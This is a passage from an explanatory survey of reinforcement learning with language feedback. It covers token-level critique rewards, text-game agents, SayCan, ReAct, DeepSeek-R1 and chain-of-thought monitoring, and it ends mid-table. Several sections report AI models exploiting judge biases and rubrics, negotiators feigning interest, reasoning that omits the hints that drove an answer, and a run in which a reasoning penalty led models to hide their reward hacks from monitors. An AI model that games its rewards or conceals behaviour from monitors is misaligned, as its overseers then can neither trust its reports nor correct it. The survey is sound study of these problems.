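With these instructions, the agent learned the exact path after four comments in 13 of 51 runs (25.5%). It never did so when people commented without instructions, compared pairs of paths or gave comments that the system reduced to a single sentiment score. When given the true reward for every square it visited, the agent learned the exact path in 25.0% of runs.

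After the first round, comments had reduced the agent's errors more than the true rewards had. A person can name a good square that the agent hasn't visited, while the reward function scores only the squares on the agent's path. But by the fourth round, the true rewards produced fewer errors on average.

About 29% of the labels from comments were still wrong, compared with 36% of those from comparisons. The study measures feedback in rounds, not time, and writing a comment probably takes longer than choosing between two paths. Its sentiment baseline spreads one score over the whole path, which is cruder than the full method of Sumers and colleagues. The results are therefore good evidence that linking feedback to specific parts of a path helps, but they don't establish how the two language-based methods compare.

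### Scoring steps and tokens

For a language model, the equivalent of labelling squares is scoring parts of an answer. Process supervision scores each reasoning step, usually with a reward model trained on labelled steps. Unlike ordinary GRPO, it can penalize one faulty step and still reward the sound ones before it. It can also penalize an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematical rubrics that catch unsound reasoning a check of the final answer would miss.

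Many answers don't divide neatly into steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, used written critiques to locate the relevant phrases instead:

1. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique and quotes the phrases that the critique identifies as good or poor.
2. A smaller model learns to produce the same critiques and quotations, and becomes the reward model.
3. During reinforcement learning, each token $y_t$ in a good phrase gets a reward $\delta_t$ of 1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all others get 0.

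In the simplest version, $\delta_t$ replaces the advantage in the policy gradient. In practice, PPO first combines these rewards with estimates of future reward and a penalty for drift.

In one example, a model had to write a program that checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined, in either order, so that every bracket has a partner. Its first program did not join the strings. An ordinary reward model scored it −2, and several PPO updates did not correct the mistake. Text2Grad produced a critique that said to check both orders, and its reward model penalized the faulty loop. After an update, the model wrote a program that passed all the tests.

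The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on three kinds of task:

| Method | Code, average pass rate | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Questions, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score per answer | 62.5% | 0.262 | 32.4 |
| PPO with process rewards | 60.3% | 0.254 | Not tested |
| Text2Grad without reasoning before labelling | 59.2% | 0.275 | 28.6 |
| Full Text2Grad | 66.1% | 0.291 | 34.7 |

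ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches the wording of a human-written one, and AlpacaEval measures how well models follow general instructions. Finer scores aren't automatically better. In the third row, where GPT-4o labelled phrases without first explaining its judgement, the trained model did worse on code and questions than one trained with a single score per answer.

The reward model is also much less reliable on some tasks than on others. Of the code tokens it marked as bad, 84% were also bad according to GPT-4o's labels, compared with only 46% for general questions. A wrong negative label trains the language model to avoid a token that GPT-4o considered acceptable or even good.

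Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, kept an overall score and used the written diagnosis to decide where it should have the most effect. Their model writes small interactive web applications. A judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and compares it with a list of requirements. An application gets 0 if its format or source code is invalid and 0.1 if the code is valid but wouldn't run. If it passes those checks, its reward is

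$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1-P)$$

$P$ is the sum of the penalties for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. Suppose a timer application has two seriously faulty rules, penalised 0.12 each, and a serious display problem, penalised 0.06. Then $P = 0.3$ and the reward is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. Under a pass/fail rubric it would get 0, the same as an application that doesn't start.

The judge also quotes the code responsible for each fault. A program finds the tokens for that code and for related code, such as a function that calls the faulty one. GRPO calculates the advantage from a group of eight applications as usual. When the advantage is negative, the system multiplies it by 3.0 for the quoted tokens and 1.5 for related tokens, and leaves it unchanged for the rest.

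Whether the timer's errors get this extra penalty depends on the rest of the group. If the group's mean reward is 0.84 and its standard deviation is 0.2, the timer's advantage is −0.4. The faulty tokens then get −1.2, related tokens −0.6 and the rest −0.4. If the mean is 0.60 instead, the advantage is +0.8. The system leaves the faulty and related tokens at +0.8 and multiplies the advantage of the others by 1.2, giving +0.96. So even the faulty code becomes more probable, though it is reinforced less than the rest.

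The researchers tested each part of the method on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of web applications:

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Pass/fail reward | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with diagnosed code always penalized | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with diagnostic weights | 41.25% |

The pass/fail reward barely helped, probably because many groups contained no application that met every requirement, which made every advantage in those groups 0. The graded reward added 6 points and the diagnostic weights another 8.25. Penalizing faulty code in every application worked less well, perhaps because the penalty sometimes conflicted with the comparison within the group. On a second benchmark, ArtifactsBench, the full method raised the score from 71.71 to 76.19.

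The diagnoses may not account for the whole 8.25-point gain. The weights make updates larger overall as well as redirecting them, and the experiment didn't test the same weights on randomly chosen tokens. The gains were also uneven, and the pass rate for tools, one of six types of application, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. The judge doesn't run the applications during training, so it can miss faults that appear only in use.

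Turning a critique into numbers loses the correction it contains, even when each token gets its own reward. In the brackets example, the critique described the missing check, but a reward of −1 on the loop only makes that loop less likely, so the model still has to find a better one by sampling. A model that reads the critique during training can use the correction directly.

### When the score rises but the behaviour doesn't improve

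A policy trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the actual quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because $B$ has grown by 0.3, the answers are no better. With GRPO, a bias that affects every answer in the group equally cancels out when the group's average is subtracted. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel, because some answers in a group are longer than others, so training favours the longer ones.

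When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training in the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training helped, because people could then judge the agent's latest behaviour. In Constitutional AI, too much training led the model to answer most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

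Rubrics have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026). A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including particular content. The trained model met more of these criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, but did worse on criteria about what to leave out.

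The judges without the rubric could have their own biases, such as a preference for short answers. But the model did worse on the rubric's own criteria about what to leave out, which supports the survey's conclusion that it was exploiting the reward.

As with generated reward code, a tester needs an independent judgement. A second judge can provide this by scoring saved versions of the policy. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which further training against a reward model eventually lowered the score from a more trusted reward model. Training should stop when the second judge's score levels off. Tracking the length of answers and the frequency of stock phrases also helps.

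*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. Leaving out 30–50% worked best. When scored by a stronger judge, results improved by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on ResearchQA, another benchmark. But the method can't correct a fault that most of the criteria share. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards adding content, a random half of the criteria will usually reward it too. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty criteria before training.

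## Letting the agent act and reason in language

An agent whose policy produces text has far more possible actions than one that chooses from a short, fixed list. BabyAI's agent responds to a sentence with one of a handful of actions, such as a turn or a step, while InstructGPT responds with another sentence. Researchers ran into the problem of having so many possible actions in text adventure games, some years before language models could write useful answers.

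### Typing commands in a text game

In a text game, the player reads a description of a place and types a command such as "go east". The player never sees the game's underlying state, and the game may describe the same room in several ways.

Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play two such games from the score alone. A recurrent network read the description and turned it into a list of numbers. A second network used that list to estimate the return of each command. The researchers limited most of the problem by allowing only commands with one verb $a$ and one object $o$, whose values the network estimated separately and then averaged:

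$$Q(s,a,o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Q(s,a) + Q(s,o)\big]$$

The larger game, Fantasy World, had 6 verbs and 37 objects. That makes 222 commands, but the network needed only 43 outputs.

Averaging can't represent every set of values. Suppose "eat apple" and "open door" are each worth 1 in some room, while "eat door" and "open apple" are each worth −1. The first two values add up to 2 and the last two to −2, but the formula forces the totals to be equal because both pairs of commands contain the same four words. An agent in that room could therefore choose a bad command such as "eat door". This limitation matters less when one command is clearly best in each situation.

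In the smaller game, Home World, the researchers wrote quests whose meaning depends on word order, such as "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now". Here the player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple. Swapping "sleepy" and "hungry" sends the player to bed instead, even though both quests contain the same words. An agent that received only word counts completed 46% of quests, and the agent with the recurrent network completed all of them.

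In Fantasy World, where the quest was to cross a broken bridge, word order mattered less. An agent using word counts completed the quest in 82% of attempts, one using counts of neighbouring word pairs in 97%, and the recurrent network in 96%. The recurrent network still earned the highest reward, partly because it crossed in fewer steps.

*An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) reports that several later text-game agents read their descriptions in the same way. One also built a graph of what it had encountered during the game, information that a description of the current room leaves out.

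The 222 commands depend on a strict template. The table shows the effect of loosening it. The third and fourth rows use Fantasy World's vocabulary of 1,340 words.

| What the agent may write | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| One verb and one object | 222 |
| One verb and two objects | 8,214 |
| Any two words | 1.8 million |
| Any four words | 3.2 trillion |
| Ten tokens from a modern vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{50}$ |

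Nearly all of these strings are nonsense, so an agent that types at random will rarely produce a command that does anything. *TextWorld* (2018), which introduced a program for generating text games of adjustable difficulty, reviews attempts to narrow the choice of commands, including two that relied on knowledge from text outside the game. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that capture how words relate, to find verbs that suit a given noun. The other pre-trained a network on fantasy books and used it to extract keywords from descriptions of scenes.

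Some games avoid the problem by offering a list of options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015) encodes the situation and each option separately, then combines the two encodings into a value. In a scene where the player is drowning and a hand comes into view, the trained agent gave "Reach for it" a value of 18.0 and "I still don't know what to do" a value of −9.0. Because the network takes the option's text as input, it can score a sentence it has never seen, unlike a network with one output per command, but it can't write the options itself.

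### Plans that the agent writes for itself

Language can also be an intermediate step inside the agent, between what it sees and how it moves. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2018), in *Learning with Latent Language*, used sentences to help an agent adapt to new tasks. In their treasure-hunting game, the treasure's position depends on a landmark. The agent first learned to follow descriptions, for example one that sends it to the left of a triangle. For a new task it received no description, only a reward for finding the treasure. It then took these steps:

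1. It generated a number of candidate descriptions.
2. It acted on each one and recorded the reward.
3. It kept the description that had earned the most and continued training from there.

Searching over sentences is an efficient way to explore. If there are eight landmarks and the treasure lies on one of four sides of one of them, 32 sentences cover every possibility. An agent following any of these sentences takes a purposeful route on any map, whereas an agent that randomly changes its individual moves mostly wanders. The method works best when the agent can already follow a sentence that comes close to describing the new task.

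Hu, Yarats and colleagues (2019) split the agent into two networks in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*. In a real-time strategy game, an instructor network writes an order based on the situation, for instance to train more archers. An executor network carries it out by controlling the individual units. Both networks learned by imitating people, from 76,000 pairs of instructions and actions.

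Agents that wrote orders beat agents that copied human actions directly, partly because of the structure of the sentences. An executor that reads the words can connect an order for two archers with one for three, but it has to learn the two orders separately if each is an arbitrary code.

Anyone watching such an agent can read its orders and see what it is trying to do, as long as the words keep their ordinary meanings. Hu and colleagues' networks learned those meanings from people, but training a network on reward can change how it uses the words.

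### How reward pulls language away from English

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate. Two agents divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, and then trained with the points they won as the reward.

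The reward depends on the final deal and not on the wording. If both agents swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball", every negotiation would still end in the same deal with the same reward, so training on that reward does not favor English. Any odd phrase that happens to come before a good deal becomes more probable, and if the other agent is learning too, it can adapt to the phrase. When the researchers updated both agents, their language diverged from human language. One widely reported transcript from the project contains the phrase "balls have zero to me to me to me".

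The researchers responded by training only one agent against a frozen partner that had learned from people, and by mixing in more training on imitating human dialogues. If the trained agent says "hat" when it wants a ball, the partner misunderstands and the agent loses points. One can also test for drift by replacing one of the two agents with a frozen model or a person and checking whether the score falls.

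A frozen partner preserves only the uses of language that affect its responses. The negotiators feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so they could concede those items later. These messages were misleading, though written in good English. The KL penalty in RLHF is similarly limited, because it penalizes improbable wording but may barely penalize a fluent false sentence.

Agents with an instructor and an executor can drift in the same way if they train together on reward. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) proved in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* that training on several tasks at once prevents this drift in a family of simple signalling games. In a complex strategy game, the same approach reduced drift and made learning more efficient. Roughly speaking, a private meaning that works in one task tends to cause mistakes in another.

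### Pretrained models as policies

A pretrained language model gives almost no probability to most of the $10^{50}$ nonsense strings, which removes much of the exploration problem. But its probabilities don't reflect what a particular robot can do in a particular room. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google (2022) introduced SayCan, which adds this information through a value function.

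In SayCan, a robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description. A language model estimates how likely each description is as the next step, given the user's request and the steps so far. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the probability that each skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and chooses the skill with the highest product.

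Suppose a user has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. These made-up numbers show the calculation:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

If SayCan used only the language model, the robot would try to pick up a sponge before finding one. The value function leads it to look for a sponge first, and SayCan then scores all the skills again. Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan for 84% of them and successfully carried out 74%. Without the value function, only 67% of its plans were suitable.

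SayCan's model ranks sentences that someone else wrote. ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model write freely by adding a new kind of action, the thought. If $A$ is the set of actions in the environment and $L$ is the set of all texts, the agent chooses from $A \cup L$. A thought doesn't change the environment, only the text that the model reads before its next choice. For example, a model looking for a pepper shaker might write that shakers are usually in cabinets or on countertops, and then go to the first cabinet.

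In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks. The best prompt without thoughts completed 45%, and an agent that had trained on a large number of demonstrations completed 37%. ReAct needed only one or two worked examples in its prompt. Its weights never change, however, so it starts the next task with the same weaknesses. (Reflexion later added written comments between attempts.)

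GLAM, by Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), does change the weights. Its agent plays a version of BabyAI in which text describes the grid. For each of six action phrases, the system computes the probability that the language model would write it next, then rescales the six so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P_{\text{LM}}(a' \mid s)}$$

If the model gives "turn left" a probability of 0.02, "go forward" 0.01 and the other four phrases 0.0025 each, the total is 0.04, so the agent turns left 50% of the time and goes forward 25% of the time. The system ignores the other 96% of the model's probability, which belongs to texts that aren't actions. PPO then adjusts the language model's weights to earn more reward.

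The pretrained model learned faster than a similar network that started from random weights, so pre-training helped, beyond any benefit from the choice of network. The model also learned faster than an agent that scored options as the 2015 paper did. A child could learn the same environment in minutes, but the agent still needed many thousands of steps.

### Training the reasoning on a score

ReAct's thoughts come from imitating examples in a prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can develop long written reasoning when the reward checks only the final answer and the layout. DeepSeek took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The model received an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for placing its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models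 at this stage because the policy might exploit them.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one raised this to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. Liu and colleagues found similar self-checking in the model before any reinforcement learning, so the training probably made this existing behaviour more frequent and more useful.

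The reasoning was also hard to read and often switched between languages. As with the negotiators, the reward did not discourage this, because a correct answer earned the same reward even if an English solution included a line of Chinese.

DeepSeek first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable examples. It then added a language consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. Suppose four correct rollouts have shares of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. With an accuracy reward of 1, the totals are 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8, and the advantages are 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the advantages to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With the accuracy reward alone, this group would produce no update, but the added reward pushes the model firmly towards using one language.

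DeepSeek found that this consistency reward slightly lowered performance but kept it for readability. The reward measures only which language the words come from, so fluent English unrelated to how the model reached its answer would receive full reward. After several further stages of training, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

### Values and updates in words

Even in DeepSeek-R1, the judgement of an attempt is a number. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, put that part into language too. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

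$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Their version replaces each value with a written evaluation, $V^L$:

$$V^L(s) = G_1\Big(G_2\big(d(a,r,s'),\, V^L(s')\big)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is a description of one move and its result. The function $G_2$ combines this description with the evaluation of the next state, replacing the plus sign in the original. $G_1$ merges the results for different moves, replacing the average. A language model computes both functions.

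The researchers tried this on a 4 × 4 grid with goals in the top left and bottom right corners. Every move gives a reward of −1, and the policy under evaluation moves in a random direction. In the numerical version, with $\gamma = 1$ and all values starting at 0, the first sweep gives every non-goal square a value of −1. The table shows the second sweep for the square immediately to the right of the top left goal, with an example of what a language model might write for the same moves.

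| Move | Numerical update | Written update |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to the goal | −1 + 0 = −1 | Costs 1 and ends the journey |
| Right | −1 − 1 = −2 | Costs 1, with no known route from there |
| Down | −1 − 1 = −2 | Costs 1, with no known route from there |
| Up, into the wall | −1 − 1 = −2 | Costs 1 and goes nowhere |
| All four together | −1.75 | Move left: it reaches the goal at a cost of 1 |

The written result is more informative because it names the goal and the move that reaches it. But it describes the best move rather than the value of the random policy, which moves left only a quarter of the time. Further numerical sweeps bring this square's value to −14, because a random walker needs 14 moves on average to reach a goal. In the experiment, GPT-4 also picked out the most promising actions, although its task was to evaluate the policy, so $G_1$ in effect took a maximum where the equation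 has an average.

After four sweeps, the written evaluations identified the best action in every square. With conventional numerical sweeps, three are enough for moving to the highest-valued neighbouring square to give a shortest path from everywhere. The results on this grid therefore don't support Feng and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms conventional policy iteration. The numerical sweeps also need only simple arithmetic, whereas the written version has to query GPT-4 about each square.

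The written version also loses the guarantees that make the original reliable. Let $T$ stand for one numerical sweep. For any two sets of values $V$ and $W$,

$$\max_s |TV(s) - TW(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 9 after one sweep and at most 3.5 after ten. The values therefore converge to a single correct answer from any starting point. Another theorem guarantees that switching to the actions with the highest exact values never makes the policy worse.

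Neither result holds for text. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two written evaluations, so the inequality can't be stated, and a summary may introduce an error that none of its sources contained. The researchers acknowledge that their equations are analogies and leave a rigorous theory to future work.

The consequences appeared in Frozen Lake, a grid that has holes and on which the agent sometimes slips. GPT-4 lost track of the many possible outcomes until the researchers gave it fixed headings, such as immediate risk and safest path. The policy's average value rose from 0.062 to 0.217 in the first round and 0.326 in the second, fell to 0.261 in the third, and rose to 0.327 in the fourth. Exact policy iteration would not have produced the drop. The final policy reached about 59% of the optimal value of 0.555. The researchers traced the shortfall to facts that GPT-4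 invented and carried from one update to the next.

A longer paper with the same title, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), trains the models instead of only prompting them. The cycle resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with a learned value function:

1. A small language model plays the game, writing its reasoning before each move.
2. A larger model reads several continuations of the game and summarises them as a written evaluation.
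3. A second small model learns to write such evaluations.
4. The larger model compares the evaluations of several possible moves and writes out a reasoned choice.
5. The first model learns to imitate that choice, including the reasoning.

Outcomes still drive the learning, but they reach the policy as text to imitate and not as an advantage.

The trained evaluations were much better than prompted ones. In Breakthrough, a board game largely unfamiliar to language models, a trained 8-billion-parameter model judged which side was ahead with more than 85% accuracy. The best prompted model reached 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a set of mazes, looking a few moves ahead before writing an evaluation also led to better routes than evaluating each move directly.

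In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, the method raised the win rate from about 0.4 to 0.9 and beat a model trained with PPO. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the PPO model had no teacher, while the method used a 70-billion-parameter model to write the summaries and improved moves. The small model did play better than its teacher did when prompted, so its gains didn't come from imitation alone.

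Feng and colleagues also argue that a scalar reward can damage written reasoning. They compared their Frozen Lake agent with one trained by RAGEN, a method that applies policy gradients to both the reasoning and the actions. In the example they give, the RAGEN agent's reasoning was meaningless after training, while their own agent still analysed the position. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but it fits the mechanism behind drift, since a reward that depends only on the move doesn't constrain reasoning that has no effect on the move.

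### Whether the reasoning reports what the policy does

A model's reasoning can be readable and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. One test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model chooses A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

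Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the hint 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's consistency reward had made its reasoning easier to read but still left the hint unmentioned in most of these cases.

The omitted information remains inside the network. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) used hints to compare ways of detecting what influenced an answer. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning.) Some of the models did part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. The most consistent detector was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity as it produces the answer. It worked well whether or not the reasoning was in words.

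Written reasoning is still useful to people who oversee these models. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor with access to the reasoning detects misbehaviour better than one with access only to the actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Most leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

Training can reduce that usefulness if a penalty reaches the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which this happened. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures on reward hacking:

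| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of words related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, while the number mentioned in the model's reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone counting only the mentioned hacks would wrongly conclude that the model was hacking less.

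The learning rule explains why mentions of hacking dropped. If a hack earns the full reward and the penalty applies only when the reasoning mentions the hack, an unmentioned hack earns the highest total. Policy gradients then make unmentioned hacks more probable, even if the model does not intend to conceal them. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

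Keeping penalties away from the reasoning doesn't remove every threat to monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* lists changes in training data and continued scaling among the others. Scaling could matter because a model that can do more steps internally depends less on its text, which may then reveal less about how the model reached an answer.

The network's design also affects how much of the reasoning happens in language. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets some of the reasoning happen outside the usual sequence of written steps. The policy would do that part of its reasoning without language, even if its answers and actions were still in words.

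*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) aims to make a model's written reasoning retain as much information as possible about the output that follows, whereas the penalty in Google's run discouraged mentions of hacking. Its training method uses no labels for good or bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, and more of the written reasoning affected the output.

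## Choosing the source of written feedback

A policy that works in text can also read written feedback on its own attempts. Developers mostly get this feedback from paid annotators, product users, tools such as compilers and tests, and other language models.

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns a product's average rating, or `None` if nobody has rated the product yet. It writes this:

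```python
1  def average_rating(ratings):
2      total = 0
3      for r in ratings:
4          total = total + r
5      return total / len(ratings)
```

The function works until it meets a product without ratings, when it divides by zero. The sources would typically comment on it like this:

| Source | Comment | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| User | "That's wrong." | The input that fails, the faulty line and the repair |
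| Unit test | `average_rating([])` should return `None` | The faulty line and the repair |
| Python interpreter | Division by zero, line 5 | The result that the function should return instead |
| Annotator or model critic | "Before line 5, return `None` if the list is empty." | Whether the comment is right |

### How the content of a comment sets the speed of learning

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie et al., 2025) analyses an agent that never sees its reward and learns only from comments. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action. After each comment, it discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has read.

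Their main example is a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $n$ options for each step. The table gives the growth rates they derive. Its last column gives the number of attempts a careful learner needs in the worst case for a five-line program with ten options per line.

| Comment after each failure | Difficulty grows with | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is wrong | $n^L$ | 100,000 |
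| The position of the first wrong step | $nL$ | 46 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 6 |
| The whole solution | a constant | 2 |

If a program has five lines with ten options each and the feedback is only "wrong", the learner may have to try all $10^5$ programs. If the feedback identifies the first wrong line, each failure rules out one option for that line, so the learner can fail at most $9 \times 5 = 45$ times. If the feedback also corrects that line, the learner fails at most once per line.

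These growth rates depend on the transfer eluder dimension, $d$, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is still informative. An action is informative if two hypotheses can both fit the comments on all earlier actions yet disagree about its reward. Xu and colleagues prove that the total regret of their algorithm, HELiX, over $T$ attempts grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$, ignoring slowly growing factors. The average regret per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero.

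The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The true description of the task is among the hypotheses, and the agent can tell what reward each hypothesis implies for each action.
2. The agent can check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis.
3. The comments are unbiased, which means that on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

Real sources often break the third assumption, because their errors tend to be in the same direction. The second assumption is also doubtful if a language model misreads a comment. $d$ is only an upper limit on difficulty. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing else about the rewards, $d$ can be infinite even though the agent needs just one more attempt.

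Language models already know a lot about their tasks, so in practice the differences are much smaller than the theory allows. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers to hard questions. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote three comments on each error. Gemini and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers.

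| Comment | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The small model gained far more percentage points, but the full correction removed a similar share of the errors that remained without any comment, 68% for Gemini and 62% for Qwen. Every comment was true because its author had planted the errors, so these results are for an ideal source of feedback.

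### Tools are accurate about what they check

A compiler or test takes very little compute to run, and its output is nearly always accurate, though it may be incomplete. The program above did divide by zero on line 5. But as Tayal and colleagues point out, a model can receive an accurate error message and still misidentify the cause. For example, the model might stop the crash by dividing by 1 whenever the list is empty, which would give every unrated product an average rating of 0.

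Knowing where the fault is helps more in a large program. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The benchmark's ten leading systems consistently failed to fix these bugs in the known way, although the models had already seen the fixes. The most common reason, in 16 cases, was that the systems didn't find the faulty code, which bug reports seldom locate.

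Tests can also check for something other than what the task describes. *PAIChecker* (2026) found a mismatch between the bug report and the accepted code change in 13.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that follows the report in one of these tasks may still fail tests that fit the accepted change.

Tests can't reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks where the original developers' change had caused a problem that was fixed only later. Each of the eleven models both completed the task and avoided the later problem in between 6.13% and 24.53% of cases. These rates somewhat understate how well the agents avoided later problems, because they also count failures at the original task, but passing the tests was still a poor guide to whether the code was sound.

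### What users write, and whether training on it helps

Users know what they wanted, which a compiler can't, and they comment without pay. In an earlier study, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, one of the researchers read 223 conversations between people and chatbots and found 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 of them:

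- 37 repeated or rephrased the request.
- 24 asked for something missing from the answer.
- 18 pointed out an error and explained it or how to fix it.
- 13 only said that the answer was wrong.
- 9 were praise.

So fewer than a fifth contained the kind of correction that helps most. Finding feedback automatically is also error-prone. A language model picked out 134 passages from the same conversations, and 58 of them were feedback. The researchers used this method to build a collection of 173,859 examples, of which about 75,000 would be real feedback at that rate.

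Real feedback can be unsuitable for training because it applies only to the person who gave it. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe may then add that it should be vegan, which others asking for the recipe may not want. In the 2026 study, a model judged that 47.9% of real feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. Training on praise could also teach a chatbot to comply with harmful requests more often. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for doing so.

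A study needs a control group to show what the comments add. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained small models on the results. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same comparison, done at Meta, with Llama-3.1-8B rewriting its own answers. Both studies used WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Higher is better in every row of the table, but the scales differ.

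| Study and trained model | Test | Rewritten from scratch | Rewritten after reading the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
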